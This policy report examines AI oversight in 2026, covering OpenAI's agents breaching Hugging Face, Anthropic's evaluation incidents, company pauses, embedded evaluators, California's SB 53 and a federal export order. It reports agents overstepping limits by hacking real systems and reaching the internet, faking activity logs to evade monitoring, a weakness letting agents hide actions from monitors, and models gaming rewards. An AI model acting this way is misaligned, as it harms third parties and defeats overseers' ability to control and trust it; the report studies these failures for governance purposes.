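| Banks with extra supervision | The Federal Reserve | Confidential warnings, sometimes penalties | Bad loans often, failures rarely |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The Federal Reserve and a state agency | Warnings that the bank was slow to resolve | One sudden failure |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Largely Boeing, under FAA rules | Boeing often kept it from the FAA | Two crashes |

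The strongest evidence that independence matters comes from Gujarat, where researchers changed auditors' incentives at random and then measured the pollution. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were already independent of the bank in this sense, so its failure had more to do with how slowly they acted. AI oversight might need both auditors who are paid by someone other than the developer and an official who must respond to serious findings by a fixed date.

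This comparison is suggestive at best, because the cases differ in many other ways. Gujarat's reformed system also had accurate measurements and a regulator that could impose severe penalties, and no experiment has tested what would have happened without them.

### Learning from disasters that hardly ever happen

Most of the good results concern frequent harms. Cal/OSHA could have learned from its injury figures within a few years that its inspections worked, and could have tried something else if they hadn't.

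Suppose there are six AI developers, and inspectors visit three of them. Without inspections, each developer has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year, and inspections halve that risk. It would take more than 1,500 years to show this with the confidence researchers normally want, because a study would need about 47 disasters at the uninspected developers and half as many at the inspected ones.

Regulators would instead have to rely on warning signs, as Hirtle and colleagues used bad loans and unstable earnings because large banks rarely fail. But a warning sign is useful only for the kinds of disaster it precedes. Bad loans would have given little warning of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, because the borrowers behind most of its bonds were almost certain to repay. Similarly, a developer might reduce its chatbot's harmful answers without becoming less likely to lose control of a model that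 can hack.

A good safety record can also mislead. The Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash. During that time, someone who judged the FAA by its results would have thought that delegating parts of certification to Boeing was working well.

Regulators can test inspectors without waiting for a disaster. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Several times a year, an AI regulator could plant a different known weakness in a copy of a model and give the copy to an auditor. An auditor that missed most of the weaknesses would lose its license. This would give regulators frequent evidence about auditors' skill and honesty, but only for dangers that somebody had already thought of.

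## What AI developers decided without binding review

To tell whether inspectors would improve AI developers' decisions, we need to know how good those decisions already are. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of safety tests that had gone wrong and of work they stopped afterward.

Some laws already applied to AI developers, including California's disclosure rules and parts of the EU's AI Act. But developers did not need outside approval for a test or a training run, and they decided for themselves when to stop, except on one occasion when the US government ordered a model withdrawn.

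### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models and data, during July tests of how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

OpenAI deliberately tested the models with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. That is defensible, because a test of a restrained model may understate what it could do without the restraints, but it makes supervising the test more important. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that software for monitoring models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests.

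OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too generous, since the company improved its monitoring with hindsight.

The choice of tasks also mattered. The 898 tasks in the test included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on those tasks caused much of the trouble, because they kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up.

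Staff had several chances to step in. The table combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorized message board, and agents were reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't learn of the board's existence |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
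| July 4–5 | Agents' activity had caused an outage | Security staff rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed |
| July 19 | A new alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision to run the tests looks better than the decisions to continue them. OpenAI already had evidence that its agents were getting around their restrictions, but the people who restarted the tests in July didn't know what colleagues had seen in May. A duty to report incidents up the hierarchy might prevent this kind of failure.

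Skipping the monitoring had saved money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the breach probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

Suppose a test uses $2 million of computing, so monitoring it costs $400,000, and a breach would cost the company $10 million. Monitoring then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a breach by more than 4 percentage points. If a breach would also cost other people $10 million, monitoring benefits society overall if it lowers the chance by more than 2 points. In May, a company that thought a breach very unlikely could have skipped monitoring without being reckless, but that choice was much harder to justify after the June alert.

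OpenAI did let outsiders examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

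### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching old transcripts from its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first three break-ins Anthropic found involved three organizations and six test runs, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April.

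The models had internet access, though their instructions said they didn't, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. Neither company noticed, nor did the two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests. Once it searched properly, it found all three incidents within two days.

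It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search. This response was quick and disrupted its own work, but it came about three months after the first breach and depended on a competitor's disclosure.

Anthropic's view of the cause changed over the following month. In July it described the incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup than a failure in how its models behave. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real and for being willing to do harm to complete a task. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of problems this severe. It had said in July that its account reflected its understanding at the time, and it published the less flattering version itself. But someone who had read only the July account would have thought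 better of the models than Anthropic later did.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two companies' disclosures don't establish an industry pattern. Axios reports that by late August, Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during testing. That makes carelessness at a single company a less likely explanation.

### How long the victims waited

Anthropic contacted the three organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI told Hugging Face soon after linking its models to the attack, but had less choice about disclosing it. Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

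An Australian case went less well. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. A company needs some time to confirm what happened, but a delay leaves the people whose files are at risk less time to protect themselves, and the company doesn't bear all of the harm that can result.

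OpenAI has searched widely for other cases since July. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. California sued the company in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). No court has yet ruled on those claims.

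### When companies stopped their own work

The same companies also gave up time and revenue for safety. Most of the decisions in the table concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for succeeding.

| Decision | What prompted it | What the company stopped | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model was learning to game its rewards | It discarded three days of training | From the last good version |
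| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks were arriving faster than staff could fix them | Changes to the tasks used in training | After about a month |
| Anthropic, July | The search for breaches | Hacking tests, and later some riskier training | Mostly by August 31 |
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face breach and a new model's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, but later for the largest planned run |
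| OpenAI, September | A research model got limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | October 1, after 11 days |

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, the new model behind the August decision, might have reached "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Fortune reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI published its account of the breach on August 26, and it restarted two days later. Astra began reaching customers on September 3.

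OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws before resuming. It chose the test, judged the repairs and set the restart date.

In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

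OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in late September. Holding back a nearly finished product is stronger evidence of restraint than pausing for a few days, because the company gives up sales that a competitor may take. But the model may have been safe to release, and outsiders can't tell because they haven't seen the test results.

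In the launch game described earlier, when its rival launched, a company waited only if it would itself bear large losses from an accident. That condition was partly met here, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of how a developer would treat a danger that fell only on people outside the company.

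Anthropic's decisions in February and April are the best evidence for leaving developers alone, because they came before the public alarm of the summer. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults and restored them only after fixing them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Part of the motive may have been commercial, since a model that games its rewards is also a worse product. The freeze didn't solve the problem. Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. Also in February, the company weakened its written promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate.

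### Inviting evaluators in

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results.

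METR is a more independent choice of evaluator. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its assessments. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

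OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements are temporary. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't check.

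Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report).

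Access to employees matters because a team at OpenAI had seen the May warning and its leaders hadn't. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, evaluators will learn less from employees who think they could be fired for talking.

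### What a regulator might have changed

A regulator might not have prevented every breach. OpenAI's took place in an internal test, so an official who reviewed only models awaiting release would have had no reason to look there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants work as an embedded evaluator, but the dates in OpenAI's account support the argument.

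Government testers have had trouble too. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Its staff are among the most experienced government testers of AI, so an agency might not have run OpenAI's or Anthropic's tests more safely.

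A rule about how to run dangerous tests might have helped more than a review of releases. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had been in force in June, the on-call staff might have stopped the test, or they might have decided that the alert wasn't severe enough for the rule to apply, since they had traced the activity and still thought it safe to continue. Anthropic's tests needed a simpler check that the internet connection was really off.

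Much of this record comes from the companies themselves, and outside evaluators have depended on their cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the companies approved what METR could disclose. Readers therefore can't tell from the published incidents which developer is the most careful.

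The pauses are also hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the July breach, before Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena and before news of a federal investigation of AI companies. But its executives could foresee such scrutiny, and they knew the government had already acted against one Anthropic model. By September, new laws were under open discussion and OpenAI itself was asking for one. Its pauses are therefore evidence of how a developer behaves when it expects officials may soon step in, and much weaker evidence of what it would do if Congress promised to leave it alone.

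## What disclosure laws have changed at AI developers

California's SB 53, the first law of its kind in the United States, had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official later said that the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Whether the law has changed what developers do depends partly on how much it requires of them.

### What SB 53 requires

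The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 computing operations, so the threshold partly accounts for the later training that Ball says older thresholds missed. Most of the bill's duties apply only to companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. But the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so the company sets its own standards. It can change them as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

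The other main duties send information to different people.

| What the company must provide or allow | Who receives it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A report with each new model, summarizing risk tests and their results | The public | The company may remove trade secrets and security details |
| Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months, but the company can set another reasonable schedule |
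| Reports of "critical safety incidents" | The Office of Emergency Services | Most kinds of incident count only if someone gets hurt |
| Warnings from employees | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers | Covers only staff responsible for the risk of such incidents |

A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

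Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and share those concerns with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This section of the law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people she can safely warn, so it might not help two of the employees OpenAI fired in October, who believe they were fired for their contacts with evaluators. Other employment laws might help them.

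Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this light approach because it leaves room for experiment and bases rules on risks that companies have demonstrated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

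### The European Union's larger fines

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. The strictest apply to models that the AI Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", starting at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Code's signatories take on obligations similar to California's.

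The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, and four months is too short to show whether larger fines make developers more careful.

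### Why nobody had to report the Hugging Face breach

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told California legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe here is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

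The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, comes closer because OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording is narrower than that. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it's doubtful that a break-in at one company meets that condition.

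SB 53 also doesn't cover most of the near misses that Kolt and colleagues want developers to report, such as a model escaping a test environment without hurting anyone. In August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his stricter 2024 bill would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

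The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Critics mainly cite Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, as an example of a company that adapted to the law without becoming safer. Since 2023, Anthropic had followed a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied specific safeguards to levels of dangerous capability and implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. In February 2026, it rewrote the voluntary policy and removed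 the implied commitment to pause.

| | Earlier voluntary policy | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can California fine Anthropic for breaking it? | The law wasn't yet in force for most of its life | Yes | Probably not directly |
| What happens when a model becomes more dangerous? | Anthropic must have set safeguards in place or, by implication, pause | Anthropic assigns a risk tier and describes its approach to safeguards | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk and its goals for reducing it |

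Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the old policy and says it defines tiers of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards. Her article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues.

Anthropic explained the split by saying the compliance framework would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the voluntary policy would describe what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This distinction is reasonable, since a company that can be fined for missing a target has a reason to set only targets it is sure to meet. But it also means the state can't easily enforce the more ambitious document.

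SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic said it was following its voluntary policy when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could sue over that statement, even if he couldn't sue over the failure to follow the policy.

Anthropic wrote the second document to comply with the law, but there is much less evidence that the law caused the company to drop the pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, which means he started in early 2025, months before Newsom signed SB 53. His reasons concern competition and the policy's effects inside the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification as a collective action problem, in which Anthropic would fall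 behind if it stopped while less careful companies continued.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned promises to pause, KQED reports. So companies that made no such split between documents seem to have felt the same pressure.

Under SB 53, a company can abandon its safety commitments if it does so openly. Even if Anthropic had used its old policy to comply with the law, it could have dropped its commitment to pause in February by publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days, and it published both at once anyway. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it wrote that the law ensures safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly".

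Some commenters on Karnofsky's post still objected to this. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large changes, and that early versions of the policy had allowed for competitors not making similar commitments. In the post, he had also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had irrevocably bound itself.

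### What happens when a finding would stop the company

Karnofsky's most useful evidence is about how the old policy affected Anthropic's judgment of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the next danger thresholds, it would need security good enough to resist attacks backed by foreign states. He saw no plausible way to build that in time without pausing, potentially for years, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though as an employee who helped run the policy he isn't a neutral judge.

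Some invented numbers show how this pressure can work on honest people. Suppose a company thinks there is a chance *q* that its model has crossed a dangerous line. Leaving a dangerous model undeclared would cost the company $100 million on average, and declaring it would remove the danger at a cost of *C*. The company gains by declaring when

*q* × $100 million > *C*.

If a declaration requires $10 million of extra safeguards, the company will make one whenever *q* is above 10%. If it requires a pause costing $80 million, the company will make one only when *q* is above 80%. When *q* is 50%, the company therefore adds safeguards under the milder rule but does nothing under the stricter one. If a pause costs more than $100 million, the company loses by declaring even when *q* is 100%.

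This can happen without anyone lying, because the evidence is often unclear enough to support either answer. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still didn't have compelling evidence that the risk was high. While the evidence remains unclear, staff who would rather not find a danger can spend a long time asking for one more test.

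The same problem would affect any law that required a developer to stop once it concluded that its own model was dangerous. SB 53 avoids this problem in its rules on which companies it covers, because revenue and computing use are fairly easy to measure. But the safeguards in each company's framework usually depend on thresholds that the company writes and tests for itself. Lawmakers could have someone else decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or replace a single drastic consequence with several smaller ones. SB 53 already requires companies to publish summaries of their test results, whatever the companies conclude, so outsiders can at least dispute them.

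Anthropic's own solution was its new Risk Reports, which describe how dangerous its models are without any finding automatically triggering a pause. Karnofsky expects this to make honesty easier. The drawback is that a company could honestly report a high risk and carry on, although Anthropic would then have to explain what it knew about competitors' models and what it had done to warn the public.

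### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect.

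OpenAI answered that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company had no definitive test for such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

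Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This criticism is fair even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, because a company that explains its rule in the same report where it applies the rule can choose an interpretation that allows the release.

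Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can take a dispute like this to court. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At the end of September, Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other cybersecurity incidents, and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta filed his lawsuit in November.

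A clear ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex would matter more than the fine. The hypothetical company described earlier would lose $100 million in sales by waiting a month, so a $1 million penalty would hardly affect it, and SB 53 has no rule for counting violations when a company breaks one promise for several weeks. But if a court held that companies are bound by the ordinary meaning of their frameworks, every developer would have to write its framework more carefully. Some would make clearer promises, and others would make fewer.

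### What outsiders can now check

The Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law did not cause those frameworks, so we should expect it to mainly affect companies that had published little or ignored what they had published.

Gallagher describes one case from before the law. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a full framework, six months after its own deadline. xAI wrote that it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said that the limit didn't apply to coding. Nobody could fine xAI for this at the time, but the attorney general could now fine a large developer that did the same.

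Gallagher also describes a case from after the law took effect. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded version of its Deep Think system and said that it ran on an older model whose safety tests still applied. A week later, Google published a report for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google said that it had done additional evaluations and that Deep Think was safe to launch. SB 53 requires a safety report no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model, so if she is right, the week's delay could be a violation and not just an embarrassment, as it would have been before 2026.

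These cases come from a group that looks for broken promises, so they can't show how often companies keep their promises. They do show that outsiders have begun to compare what developers write with what they release, and can now point to a possible breach of the law. But outsiders can only complain about what they can see, and neither the Midas Project nor anyone else outside the state government can read the summaries of internal risks, even though a model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

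There is a little evidence that publishing a document can change a company's decisions. When Anthropic switched on its stronger protections in 2025, it published a report explaining why it considered them adequate. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed exemptions or other changes, people often pointed out that the next update would have to explain them. He thinks this discouraged changes that would increase risk, but did not rule any of them out. Lerner and Tetlock would predict this effect, because staff knew before deciding that they would have to give reasons to readers outside the company.

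Karnofsky also believes that the old policy made Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with weapons, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly committed itself. He is less sure that this was the best use of their time, and worries that the policy's focus on protecting models from theft drew effort away from more routine security. Anthropic chose to publish both the policy and the report, so his account is evidence of what disclosure can do, but not of what happens when a reluctant company discloses only what the law requires.

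Studies of SB 53 have focused on its design. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the text with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, advises California on implementing the law. It describes the law as useful mainly for producing evidence for later policy, and says the state still needs better evaluators and enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since joined organizations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic and the Office of Emergency Services.

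The state's first summaries will provide some of that evidence, but they will combine all companies' reports without naming the companies. If the Office of Emergency Services announces that it reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026, readers won't know whether developers avoided them, failed to report them or had only incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

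## When the US government ordered a model withdrawn

Under SB 53, California can fine a developer for breaking its published promises but cannot stop a release. In June 2026, the federal government used an export law to order a model withdrawn three days after its release.

Anthropic launched two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to help them defend computer systems. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national used either version. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

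| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The Defense Department labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| June 2 | President Trump signs the executive order on voluntary model reviews |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | The department lets approved US organizations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 |
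| June 30 | The department lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| August | The administration finishes its review framework but doesn't publish it |

### An export law applied to an AI model

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. His department can privately tell a single company that it needs a license for certain exports, without writing a rule for everyone. According to law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. An expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted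 to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the first power before.

It is doubtful that these powers cover what Anthropic was doing. Customers use Fable 5 by sending requests to a data center and getting answers back, without receiving a copy of the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. Mayer Brown points out that a pending bill would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that Congress thinks it doesn't have that power now. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it went beyond the law.

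The letter also bypassed the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give ordinary export licenses. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that letters like this one don't require that review, S&P Global (2026) reports. Even if he is right about the law, another department might have asked useful questions before the order went out.

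Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress later put some of those questions to Lutnick. In a letter of June 18, they asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). We would ask much the same questions about any release decision.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

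Lutnick's letter mentioned the danger from foreign military intelligence but gave Anthropic no specific details. The immediate cause of the order was a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software.

The administration maintains that Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When legislators asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone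 call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He pointed to CAISI as the office that does such evaluations.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and published its objections the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration of the technique used to find a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without any such technique. It argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so withdrawing every model with a narrow weakness would halt practically all new releases. Anthropic still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

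Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved its release. If that is true, officials reversed their decision within three days. New evidence can justify a reversal, but a company that has just received approval can fairly expect to see that evidence.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic that weekend. At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including several that are much less capable. If so, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order took away from them. However, Anthropic made the comparison itself and had an obvious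 interest in the result.

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and an approved list of organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to partners it trusted, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was never much of a reason to take Mythos 5 from them.

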